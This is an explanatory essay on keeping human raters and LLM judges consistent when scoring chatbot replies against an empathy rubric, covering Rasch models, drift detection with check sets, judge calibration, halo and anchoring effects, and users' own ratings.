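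It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (2016) tested raters immediately after training and again after two weeks without using it. Trained raters' scores were closer to the experts' than untrained raters' scores. But two weeks is short for a team that plans to score replies for a year.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Suppose Carla's average empathy score this month is 2.8 and Ben's is 3.4. Carla may be more severe, or she may have had worse replies. The many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of the replies and the severity of the raters together. For any two neighbouring levels, k − 1 and k, it assumes that

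ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − severity − thresholdₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives level k, so the left side is the log-odds of level k rather than the level below it. The threshold reflects how hard it is to reach level k. Quality, severity and the thresholds are all measured on the same scale, in logits.

Suppose a reply has a quality of 1.0 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. If the rater's severity is 0, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.0 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Given that the rater chooses one of these two scores, the probability of a 4 is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62. If the rater's severity rises to 1, the log-odds fall to −0.5 and the probability falls to 0.38.

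The model gives the chance of every score once it has thresholds for the other levels. The table uses −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 as the thresholds for levels 2 to 5.

| Rater's severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 3.0 |

The same reply loses almost a full point on average when the rater is more severe.

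The model can separate rater severity from reply quality only if raters score some of the same replies, but they don't all need to score the same ones. If Anna and Ben both score some replies, and Ben and Carla both score others, Ben's scores connect Anna's to Carla's.

In *Assessing the Reliability of the Framework for Equitable and Effective Teaching* (Govindasamy, Salazar and colleagues, 2019), eight supervisors observed 59 trainee teachers and scored them on a rubric that describes four levels for each skill. The supervisors had several years' experience evaluating teachers, and their training included videos for scoring practice. Govindasamy and colleagues found the ratings reliable but concluded that the raters needed more training.

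They also added a term to the model for the time of each observation. Such a term can't by itself distinguish improving trainees from increasingly lenient supervisors, because both raise scores. A team whose developers update the chatbot every month has the same problem. If every reply's quality and every rater's severity fell by 0.5, the difference between them would stay the same, and so would every predicted score. To tell a change in quality from a change in severity, the team needs some replies that it knows haven't changed.

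### Letting severity change over time

The basic model gives each rater a single severity for the whole project. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives each rater a separate severity for each period and assumes that it is probably close to the previous one:

severity in this period ~ Normal(severity in the last period, σ)

Each rater has their own σ, which is small for someone steady and large for someone who drifts. The assumption matters most when a rater has scored few replies in a period, because without it a handful of unusually high scores can look like drift.

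Uto tested the model on 134 essays by Japanese university students. Ten raters each scored all the essays on a five-level rubric over four days, taking about a quarter of them each day in their own random order. Five more raters were told to score badly in specific ways, three of them by changing their severity from day to day. The table shows the estimated severities for five of the 15 raters.

| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | σ |
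|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 4 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| 11 (told to become more severe) | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 12 (told to become more lenient) | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |

The model recovered the drift that Uto had asked for. Of the ten ordinary raters, most were steady, three changed somewhat in the first few days, and Rater 4 changed every day.

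Even the smaller changes could affect scores. Uto's version of the formula multiplies the right-hand side by 1.7, so Rater 6's fall of 0.46 between the first and third days equals 0.78 logits. For an essay on the border between two levels, that would raise the chance of getting the higher level from about 40% to 60%. A written rubric didn't prevent this drift, although the experiment can't show whether Rater 6 would have drifted more without one.

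Uto also simulated scores from raters whose true severities were known. With two raters per essay, the typical error in the estimated severities was 0.277 with the assumption about neighbouring periods and 0.401 without it. When every rater scored every essay, the errors were 0.165 and 0.244. This comparison favours the assumption because the simulated raters drifted the same way the model assumes. But the model also fitted the real essay scores better with the assumption.

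The smallest simulations used 100 essays and five raters, which is more than many chatbot teams have. A check set is a simpler way to start.

### Re-scoring a check set

The job-seeker's team can build its check set from the scored replies it held back when choosing examples, making sure the set covers every level. It then mixes these replies into each rater's normal work at intervals, without identifying them as checks, so that raters don't take special care. Raters may start to recognise a memorable reply, so the team needs some spares.

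Suppose Carla scores ten check responses for empathy, and her scores match the agreed ones. A month later she scores them again:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| A month later | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

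A paired t-test compares the average change with the amount of change that chance would produce. The changes have a standard deviation of 0.42, so the standard error of their mean is 0.42 / √10 = 0.133, and

t = 0.8 / 0.133 = 6.0

With ten responses, any t above about 2.3 is significant at the usual 5% level. Carla has become more lenient by somewhere between half a level and just over one level.

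Carla gave only two of the ten responses the same score both times. The correlation between her two sets of scores is still 0.96, because she puts the responses in nearly the same order. A team that checked only the correlation would conclude that she was almost perfectly consistent. Weighted kappa counts the shift in her scores but is still 0.75, which many papers would call "substantial" agreement.

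The t-test can also miss drift. If Carla's second scores had been eight 3s followed by two 4s, her mean would still be 3.2 and t would be 0, even though she had stopped using most of the scale. The correlation would fall to 0.72, and the standard deviation of her scores from 1.3 to 0.4. The team should therefore check the mean, the spread and the correlation together.

Ten responses were enough here because Carla's scores changed more uniformly than a real rater's would. If the changes had a standard deviation of 0.8, we could reliably detect only large shifts with ten responses, since the average change would have to reach 0.57 to be significant. With 30 responses, an average change of 0.30 would be enough.

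False alarms are also likely. Five raters and six dimensions make 30 tests a month, and one or two will be significant by chance even if nobody has drifted. A sensible rule is to act only if the change is also large, say half a level, or appears again at the next check.

The team should also average the changes across all raters. Comparing raters with the agreed scores will reveal whether everyone has become more lenient by a similar amount, which comparing raters with one another would miss.

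### What to do about a rater who has drifted

The team should first find out why Carla's new scores differ from the agreed ones. It can ask her to explain a few of her scores before showing her the agreed ones. If she says that "rough" names a feeling, she is using a rule that isn't in the rubric, and the team should check whether Ben uses it too. If she has a good argument for the rule, the team can change the rubric and give it a new version number. If she can't explain the scores, she may be tired or scoring too fast.

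Retraining then works like the original training, with new replies and a discussion of each difference. Before Carla returns to normal scoring, she should pass a check on replies that didn't come up in the discussion. Retraining doesn't correct the scores she has already given.

Every score Carla has given since her last successful check is now in doubt. If she scored 800 replies that month, a rater who passed the check could re-score about 20 from each week to find roughly when the change began. The team could then re-score only the replies she scored after that point.

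Statistical adjustment is cheaper, since it subtracts the rater's estimated change in severity from the scores. Zupanc and Štrumbelj estimated how much this would help with their essays, which two teachers had each scored out of 50. Without the correction, rater effects put half of the final scores off by at least 2 points and a tenth off by at least 5. Correcting for severity lowered those thresholds to 1.5 and 4 points, about as much as adding a third teacher would. Most of the remaining error came from teachers' inconsistency, which this correction can't remove.

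Carla now gives a 5 both to replies she used to give a 4 and to those she used to give a 5. Subtracting 0.8 turns all of these scores into 4.2, and no adjustment based on her scores alone can separate the two groups. Adjustment may be good enough for an average over hundreds of replies, but if the team needs the score of a particular reply, someone has to score it again.

How much of this is necessary depends on the order in which Carla scored the replies. If her queue mixed replies from the old and new chatbots at random, her leniency raised both averages by roughly the same amount, and the comparison may still be sound. If she scored the old chatbot's replies first and the new one's a month later, the team can't trust the comparison until another rater has re-scored a sample of both.

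## Giving the rubric to an LLM judge

With the job-seeker's rubric in its prompt, an LLM judge can score thousands of chatbot replies overnight. It doesn't get tired or agree on unwritten rules with a colleague. But like Carla, it can score too harshly, let its score on one dimension affect its score on another, and apply different standards from one month to the next. It may also score by what a 5 usually means instead of what the rubric's descriptor for a 5 requires.

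### Whether the judge follows the descriptors

One way to test whether a judge follows the descriptors is to reverse the scale's numbering. Suppose the team renumbers the empathy levels so that 1 is the best and 5 is the worst, but leaves the wording of each level unchanged. A reply that used to earn a 4 should now earn a 2. If the judge follows the descriptors, subtracting the new score from 6 should give the original score.

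*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reports this test for seven judges on five benchmarks, with "5 = excellent" changed to "1 = excellent". Some disagreement is unavoidable, because judges don't always repeat their own scores even at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness. The researchers therefore ran the ordinary scale twice and used the result as a baseline:

excess disagreement = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary run and the converted reversed run

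The table shows three of the judges on SummEval, the set of news summaries. Agreement is the share of identical scores.

| Judge | Two ordinary runs | Ordinary and reversed | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Most of GPT-5.4's disagreement is ordinary noise, while Gemma gives nearly identical scores on repeated runs and changes them when the scale is reversed. Without the baseline, the two models look almost equally good.

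The excess was above the study's threshold of 0.02 in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 25 of those 30 the confidence interval also excluded zero. However, a reversed scale is unusual, and people would probably make mistakes with it too. Gemma still gave the same converted score to about four in five summaries, so the descriptors did affect its scoring.

Most of the benchmarks described only the ends of the scale. BiGGen-Bench, the closest to an anchored rubric, described every score from 1 to 5. Its excess still ranged from 0.008 to 0.242, so full descriptors don't guarantee that a judge will follow them. For six of the seven judges, theory of mind (working out what someone else thinks or feels) was among the three worst-affected abilities on BiGGen-Bench, and it is close enough to empathy to be a concern. Judges did better on criteria they could check against a source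 text. The researchers suggest that such criteria leave less for the judge to fill in, but safety had fairly explicit criteria and still showed a large excess.

Their remedy is to score each reply in both directions and average the results. A reply that gets a 4 on the ordinary scale and a converted 3 on the reversed one gets 3.5. On the two benchmarks with graded human ratings, this improved agreement with people in 13 of 14 cases. However, averaging any two runs tends to reduce noise. The researchers also compared their method with averaging two runs in the same direction, using four of the judges on all five benchmarks. Mixing directions never clearly beat both the two ordinary runs and the two reversed runs.

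Averaging stops the result from depending on an arbitrary choice of scale direction, but it doubles the cost. The job-seeker's team would do better to run the reversal test once, when it chooses a judge. The dimensions for unsolicited advice and dismissing emotions need the most careful testing, because a 5 on them is bad.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a harsher test that changes the criterion instead of the numbers. A model rewrote criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations to mean the opposite, and a judge scored the same replies again. The judge reversed its verdict as expected for only 16.8% of replies written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, since a reply that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". But such replies would have to be very common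 to explain figures this low.

Vague instructions probably make these problems worse. In tests on conversations, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to make scores less sensitive to changes in prompt wording. This is a reason to give the judge the whole descriptor rather than just a label.

### An audit of 12 judges

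An LLM judge can follow the order of a rubric's levels and still be far too strict. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied 12 LLM judges the way researchers study human examiners, and fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The judges scored 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and the rest in English. All 12 scored each Portuguese essay at least three times, and 11 did the same for the English essays.

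On the Portuguese essays, which were scored from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below. This 219-point gap is equivalent to almost a full level on a 1–5 scale. Yet the correlations between the judges' scores and the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A team that chose a judge by correlation would have had little reason to prefer one over another, and the correlations would not have shown that the choice could change the average score by 200 points.

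The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and little is known about who gave them. This makes it uncertain how severe any LLM judge was compared with a trained examiner, but it doesn't affect the spread between LLM judges. The English essays each had two trained raters, whose averages differed by about 1% of the scale. The LLM judges' averages on the same essays were spread over 15–33% of the scale.

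Scoring an essay repeatedly didn't help much. Nine of the 12 judges were already consistent enough with a single score, and the other three with two. But on three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge was less accurate than a second human rater. If a judge scores 189 points too low, averaging ten of its scores makes the result more stable but doesn't correct the error.

The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models:

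| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so a team can't assume that newer versions of a model keep getting stricter.

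Sunkavalli then tested remedies, which was not part of the original plan. The first was to re-score a check set of essays with both versions and compare the scores using the same paired t-test that revealed Carla's leniency. A set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

The second remedy was calibration. Each judge scored 100 essays that people had also scored, and the average difference was used to correct the judge's other scores. This removed the offset. For example, the false decline of 133 points between the two Sonnet versions shrank to 0.1. But the typical error across the judges fell only from 191 points to 160, because each judge also disagreed with the human scores on particular essays, which a single correction can't fix. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human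 score but failed on one severe judge's score. Calibration cut this to 10%, but the judge then passed another 16% that had failed on the human score.

A correction also applies only to the rubric it was made for. Paraphrasing the English rubric considerably changed the order of the judges from lenient to severe. On the Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some judges by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. The job-seeker's team therefore can't use another project's correction, or keep using its own after rewriting the descriptors.

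All of this evidence comes from student essays, which are longer than chatbot replies and written to be graded. The audit also limited each judge's answer to 100 tokens (a few dozen words), which left no room to give reasons before the score. The same tests will apply to empathy ratings, though the exact numbers will probably differ.

### One call per dimension

When a judge scores all six dimensions in one answer, its earlier scores might influence later ones. For example, a high score for validating emotions might raise the score for usable advice. Sunkavalli measured this halo effect as the correlation left between a judge's separate scores after accounting for essay quality and the judge's severity. Asking for each score in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. The test covered 125 essays and six inexpensive judges, five of which improved.

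Human raters show halo too. When the judges and trained raters scored the same English essays on the same dimensions, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) still uses separate calls as its main method, citing halo in both people and LLMs.

Separate calls may make judges less accurate, however. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, compared separate and joint calls for 12 judges. Separate calls lowered macro F1 by 3.0 points when the judges also had to explain their verdicts, but the difference was only 0.2 points without explanations. This is a problem for a rubric for chatbot replies, which needs both separate scores and reasons for them.

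The loss from adding explanations to separate calls was largest for truthfulness, at 4.6 points, and close to zero for naturalness and overall quality. Empathy may be more like naturalness, but that is a guess. Joint calls may also match human labels partly because they show the same halo effect as the human raters. The job-seeker's team can compare the two methods on its own human-scored replies, including those that tested for halo in the pilot. Until then, separate calls are the better default.

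### Making the judge show its evidence

An LLM writes its answer from left to right, so its explanation can influence the score only if it comes before the score. *HeartBench* (2025), a test of emotional and social skills in dialogue, requires its judge to reason before deciding whether a reply meets each criterion. The judge matched the majority view of experts on 87% of criteria, though this figure isn't corrected for chance agreement.

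Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a more elaborate method called RULERS. It works in three stages.

First, an LLM turns the written rubric into a checklist, usually of 20 items, with rules about what counts as evidence for each item. The program saves this checklist with a checksum and uses it unchanged for every text, so the judge doesn't have to reinterpret the rubric each time.

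In the second stage, the judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and supplies evidence. For a narrow item, the evidence is a word-for-word quotation, and a program checks that it appears in the sentence the judge cited. An item about organisation may need a whole paragraph as evidence. If no passage could settle an item, the judge lowers its confidence or flags the text for human review. For each quality, the judge must also explain why the score is not one level higher or lower, similar to the questions Jin and colleagues asked their essay judges.

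The program then converts the marks into a score. Suppose a checklist for the empathy scale has four items: the reply acknowledges the user's situation, names a feeling, ties the feeling to a detail, and makes a tentative guess. The chatbot's third reply begins "That's frustrating" and goes straight to advice, so it gets 2, 2, 0 and 0. This is 4 of a possible 8 marks, or halfway up the scale:

1 + (4 / 8) × (5 − 1) = 3

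That matches the score from the descriptors, but a checklist treats its items as interchangeable. A reply that acknowledged the situation and made a guess without naming a feeling would also get a 3 on the checklist, but only a 2 under the descriptors. If a team uses a checklist for a cumulative scale, it needs to count each item only when the earlier ones are met.

The third stage calibrates the judge using 200 texts that people have scored. A regression first combines the judge's scores for the separate qualities into one number. The program then matches percentiles, so a text at the 70th percentile of the judge's numbers gets the score at the 70th percentile of the human scores. This corrects a judge that is too harsh or too lenient, and spreads out the scores of one that stays near the middle of the scale.

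Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on four datasets with four LLMs. It had a higher weighted kappa with human scores than any of the four other methods in 14 of the 16 dataset and LLM combinations. The other methods had no calibration, though, so a fairer comparison adds calibration to them. The table shows weighted kappa with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Texts | Direct scoring | Direct scoring with calibration | RULERS |
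|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Sentences written from structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration accounts for about a third of the improvement on the two essay sets and more than half on the other two. With only 100 calibration texts, RULERS did worse than calibrated direct scoring on the summaries.

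Some of RULERS's remaining advantage on essays may come from essay length rather than evidence. People often give longer essays higher marks, and in a worked example, the information that RULERS passes to the regression includes length. The calibrated version of direct scoring used only the judge's score. The job-seeker's team should leave length out of its regression. Including it would be a serious mistake for a chatbot rubric, because if the human raters happened to prefer longer replies, calibration would bring back the reward for length that the descriptors were written to avoid.

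Removing the evidence requirement lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.05 across all four datasets, but each drop was small compared with its margin of error. The better reason to require evidence is that a person can check it. If the judge gives a 4 for empathy and quotes "I'm so sorry to hear that", anyone with the rubric can see that the score is wrong. The automatic check would miss this because it only confirms that the quoted words are in the reply.

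*EMPA* shows how to adapt this to empathy. Its judge must compare a reply with every level's description before choosing one, and the descriptions include signs of empathy that is only for show. The judge also rates the user's needs before the conversation starts, giving a reason for each rating and a direct quotation for each one except 0. The job-seeker's rubric needs the same exception, since a judge can't quote a feeling that the chatbot never named.

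For the chatbot's third reply, the judge's answer on the empathy scale might look like this, in the order the judge writes it:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Quotation | "That's frustrating." |
| Why not a 2? | It names a feeling that fits three unanswered requests |
| Why not a 4? | It doesn't tie the frustration to anything the user said |
| Score | 3 |

### Telling a changed judge from a changed chatbot

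If a chatbot's average empathy score falls from 3.4 to 3.0 in a week, the chatbot may have got worse, or the company that runs the judge may have updated it. Rescoring a fixed set of human-scored replies can show which happened. Those replies stay the same, so if the judge starts scoring them differently, the judge has changed.

| New replies | Check set | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fall | No change | The chatbot got worse, or users brought harder problems |
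| Scores fall | Scores fall | The judge became stricter, and the chatbot may or may not have changed |
| No change | Scores fall | The judge became stricter, which may be hiding an improvement in the chatbot |

This works as long as the judge's average distance from the human scores stays the same, even if its scores don't match them. A team that re-scored the whole set each time could detect a change without any human scores. Human scores help when the judge re-scores only a few replies at a time, because they account for some replies being better than others. They also show whether a new version of the judge is closer to human judgment or further from it.

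Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the idea on a set of summaries and on the chatbot replies in *HelpSteer2*, which were scored on five qualities, including helpfulness. The judge scored a stream of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. For every five items in the stream, it also re-scored one of 200 fixed items. Li repeated this 60 times for each kind of change.

One change was a real switch of judges from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs on *HelpSteer2* and 50 of 60 on the summaries, and never attributed it to the system being scored. Li acknowledges that this was a fairly easy test, because the alarm for the system goes off only when scores fall, and a lenient judge raises them.

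A stricter scoring prompt was a better test because it lowered most scores and set off the system's alarm too. If that alarm came first, the method waited up to 300 more items for the fixed set to show a change too. With this delay, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on *HelpSteer2* and in all 120 on the summaries. With a delay of only 50 items, it was wrong in 29 of the *HelpSteer2* runs.

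The fixed set also has to be large enough, and the judge has to re-score it often enough. In another test, Li used 50 fixed items, re-scored one of them for every 20 items in the stream, and simulated a harsher judge. The method then wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on *HelpSteer2*, an error that could lead a team to withdraw a good chatbot.

Checking the results too often also causes false alarms. A common practice is to run a significance test at the 5% level after every new score. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and when nothing had changed, this practice raised one in 75% of the *HelpSteer2* runs.

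Li avoids this with a running bet that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1. To detect a harsher judge, each re-scored item multiplies it as follows:

new stake = old stake × (1 + b × (usual gap − new gap))

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and b is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, wins and losses balance on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often anyone checks. If the judge has become harsher, the stake tends to grow. Testing five qualities in two directions takes ten bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. A team that checks once a month can use the simpler t-test, but a team with a live dashboard needs a test like this one.

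The method also missed about a third of the real declines in quality on *HelpSteer2*. And human scores can go out of date. If the team decides that "rough" names a feeling after all, the check set needs new scores before they can use it to test the judge.

### Keeping earlier scores out of the prompt

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is a bad idea to tell the judge how the chatbot's previous reply scored. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version of the prompt, a short note described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, the mark needed for acceptance, so it contained no information about the text.

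The note lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Claude, the share of texts that reached the acceptance mark fell by 22 percentage points.

Calling the text a revision generally had a smaller effect than also giving an earlier score. But the note with the score also included the attempt number, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score. For GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task, an earlier score of 1.0 had nearly the same effect as one of 3.9, as though the model treated any such note as a sign of a problem. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test high earlier scores, which might raise ratings.

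Warning the judge to ignore the note didn't solve the problem. When GPT-4.1 scored one summary, the note lowered the score by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning, and 0.63 when the model had to reason step by step. The warning did work when the task was sorting marketing messages into three categories. A wrong earlier label cut accuracy by 7.8 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and, on average, not at all with the warning. Since a warning can't be relied on, the safest course is to leave earlier scores out.

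Earlier scores can end up in a judge's context by accident. If the team scores the job-seeker's conversation in one long session, the judge's 2 for the first reply is still in its context when it scores the much better second reply. The same happens if a program asks a judge to review another judge's score. When two judges need to be independent, neither should see the other's answer.

### A set-up for the job-seeker's rubric

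The team can put the judge into service in this order:

1. Pin the judge. Choose a dated version of the model, not a name that always points to the newest one, and set the temperature to 0. In Sunkavalli's audit, the higher setting caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Record the model version, settings and full prompt next to the rubric's version number.
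2. Make a new call for each dimension of each reply. The prompt contains that dimension's descriptors and examples, the note on the user's message, and the conversation up to the reply, with no earlier scores. For usable advice, the judge first answers whether the user wanted any.
3. Ask for the evidence before the score: a quotation, the reasons against the levels on either side, and then the number. A program checks each quotation and sends any that it can't find to a person.
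4. Have people score about 100 replies for every dimension, and compare the judge's average and its order of replies with theirs. If the average is off, estimate a correction on some of the replies and test it on the rest. Large disagreements about single replies call for a different judge or clearer descriptors, since a correction won't remove them.
5. Re-score the check set every month, and before switching to any new version. Twenty essays caught most of the shifts in the audit, but each essay's score was a total over five qualities, averaged over three runs. A single score from 1 to 5 is much coarser, so 100 replies would be a safer number.
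6. If the check set shows a change, stop comparing new scores with old ones until the team has estimated a new correction. Pinning doesn't prevent this for ever, because providers retire old versions. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the audit, before it had scored the English essays. The team should therefore keep every score the old judge gave to the check set, so that it can still measure the new judge against the old one after the old one is gone.

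## What a single score leaves out, and how to recover it

Suppose the job-seeker's team now has consistent raters and checks its LLM judge every month, so a 3 for empathy means the same thing in March as it did in January. The score still leaves out much of what the raters noticed, such as how sure they were or what bothered them about the reply. The team can recover some of this information, though doing so involves trade-offs.

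### When more than one score is reasonable

Ten people read two replies to the job-seeker's first message and rate how supported each would make them feel, from 1 to 5. All ten give "That must be really disappointing" a 3. Five find "Four? Bloody hell" flippant and give it a 1, while the other five find it warm and give it a 5. Both replies average 3. A chatbot that talks to strangers should probably use the first reply, but the team couldn't tell that from the averages.

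The simplest remedy is to keep every rating and report their spread, but this takes more raters than most projects have. If half of all people would give a reply a 1 and the other half a 5, three randomly chosen raters will all give the same score a quarter of the time, and the reply will look uncontroversial. With five raters, the chance falls to about 6%.

One rater can also find several scores reasonable for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating forms hide it by requiring one answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three influences on that answer: how the rater interprets the item, lapses of attention, and how the rater chooses when more than one answer seems right.

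The way raters choose can mislead a team that is picking an LLM judge. Suppose most human raters think one could reasonably say either that "Sorry, four is a lot" names a feeling or that it doesn't. When the form makes them choose, they give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt. The team compares them with two judges:

| | Answers they find reasonable | Answer when they must choose |
|---|---|---|
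| Most human raters | Yes or no | Yes |
| Judge A | Yes or no | No |
| Judge B | Only yes | Yes |

The team would choose judge B because it matches the human label, even though only judge A captures the ambiguity that people see in the reply.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, then comparing LLM judges with people on those sets of answers. They tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial LLMs. The usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those their method selected, though a typical team would lose less.

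The job-seeker's team could let raters mark either one level or two neighbouring ones. On a five-level scale, this gives nine options, whereas allowing any set of levels would give 31, too many for raters to use carefully. The pilot raters who couldn't tell a 2 from a 3 could then have marked both, and any one rater's marks would have been enough to reveal the unclear boundary. The drawbacks are that every judgment takes longer, some raters will mark two levels to avoid thinking, and weighted kappa requires one score per rater. I would use the method in pilots and on the check set, and ask for single scores everywhere else. For a yes/no item, a simpler version is to add a "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

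### What the recipient thought

The raters so far are all outsiders, and the job-seeker might disagree with them. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, crowdworkers agreed with the recipients' own ratings more than experts did, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 versus 0.11. Lay raters may understand recipients better, but the paper suggests that social desirability, the wish to give an acceptable answer, may have inflated both crowdworkers' and recipients' ratings.

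Weighted kappa can't separate these explanations, because it penalises a difference in averages as well as a difference in order. Here is a constructed example with six replies on a seven-point scale:

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Kappa with recipients | Correlation with recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | – | – |
| Expert | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
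| Crowdworker | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The expert scores replies three points too low but ranks them exactly as the recipients did, while the crowdworker matches the recipients' average but only roughly matches their ranking. A team that compares its raters with its users should therefore report both the difference in average scores and the agreement in ranking. If an expert is only too harsh, the team can correct the scores, but an expert who gets the order wrong may be rating something users don't care about.

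In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected ratings directly from users on a larger scale. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations with chatbots built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, about anything they wanted help with. After each conversation, they rated every reply for empathy, overall and on seven dimensions, from "very poor" to "very good". They then rated the chatbot's empathy across the whole conversation. They could also mark empathy as irrelevant to a reply, and did so for just over half of the replies.

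The ratings depended a good deal on who gave them. A statistical model that included the chatbot, the type of task and the participants' measured traits accounted for 29% of the variation in the overall ratings. Giving each participant a separate baseline raised this to 50%. So some people consistently gave higher ratings than others, for reasons the study's questions about personality and attitudes to AI didn't capture.

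Participants' comments help explain why outsiders would struggle to predict these ratings. When one chatbot warned that its examples were simplified and left out edge cases, the participant using it saw this as a sign that it was really trying to understand the request. Most raters would take the warning for a routine disclaimer.

Suh and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could predict users' ratings from the transcripts. It picked the right one of five levels for 48.7% of conversations, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.369 with the users' scores. The researchers call these results encouraging, but always answering "very good" would have been right 46.7% of the time, because 314 of the 672 test conversations had that rating. The correlation is better evidence that GPT-4o's scores tracked the users', though only weakly. A current model might do better, but it still wouldn't have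 access to expectations that the user never typed.

To learn what recipients think, a team has to ask them. Participants in the study received $50 for five rated conversations and two surveys, and $10 for each further conversation. A team with a deployed chatbot can ask users without paying them, but many will ignore the question, and those who answer may be unusually pleased or annoyed. The job-seeker's team could ask a random 1% of users the question from its pilot about whether the chatbot understood their situation.

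### One bad reply in a good conversation

Users in the *SENSE-7* study also rated whole conversations lower when they had rated at least one reply as poor on some dimension. The overall empathy rating for these conversations was 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale, a large effect (1.14 standard deviations), after adjustment for the chatbot, the task and the person. Among people aged 26 to 55, willingness to use the chatbot again for the same task was also about 0.9 points lower when there had been a poor reply.

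An ordinary average of reply scores would capture part of this. The conversations averaged ten turns, and users considered empathy relevant to four or five of them. If the score for one of those turns drops two points, from "good" to "poor", the average falls by about 0.4. The observed 0.66 is larger, so a bad reply may count for more than the others when people look back on a conversation.

The evidence for this is only suggestive, because some of these conversations probably contained several poor replies. The same person also gave both ratings, so an irritable user could have lowered both. Conversations with a poor reply were longer (11.7 turns against 9.5), so they may just have had more chances to go wrong.

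A team can report the lowest score in each conversation next to the average. The chatbot's three replies to the job-seeker score 2, 4 and 3 for empathy. The average of 3 looks unremarkable, but the lowest score points to the first reply, which ignored the partner. For unsolicited advice and dismissing emotions, where a 5 is bad, the team would report the highest score instead.

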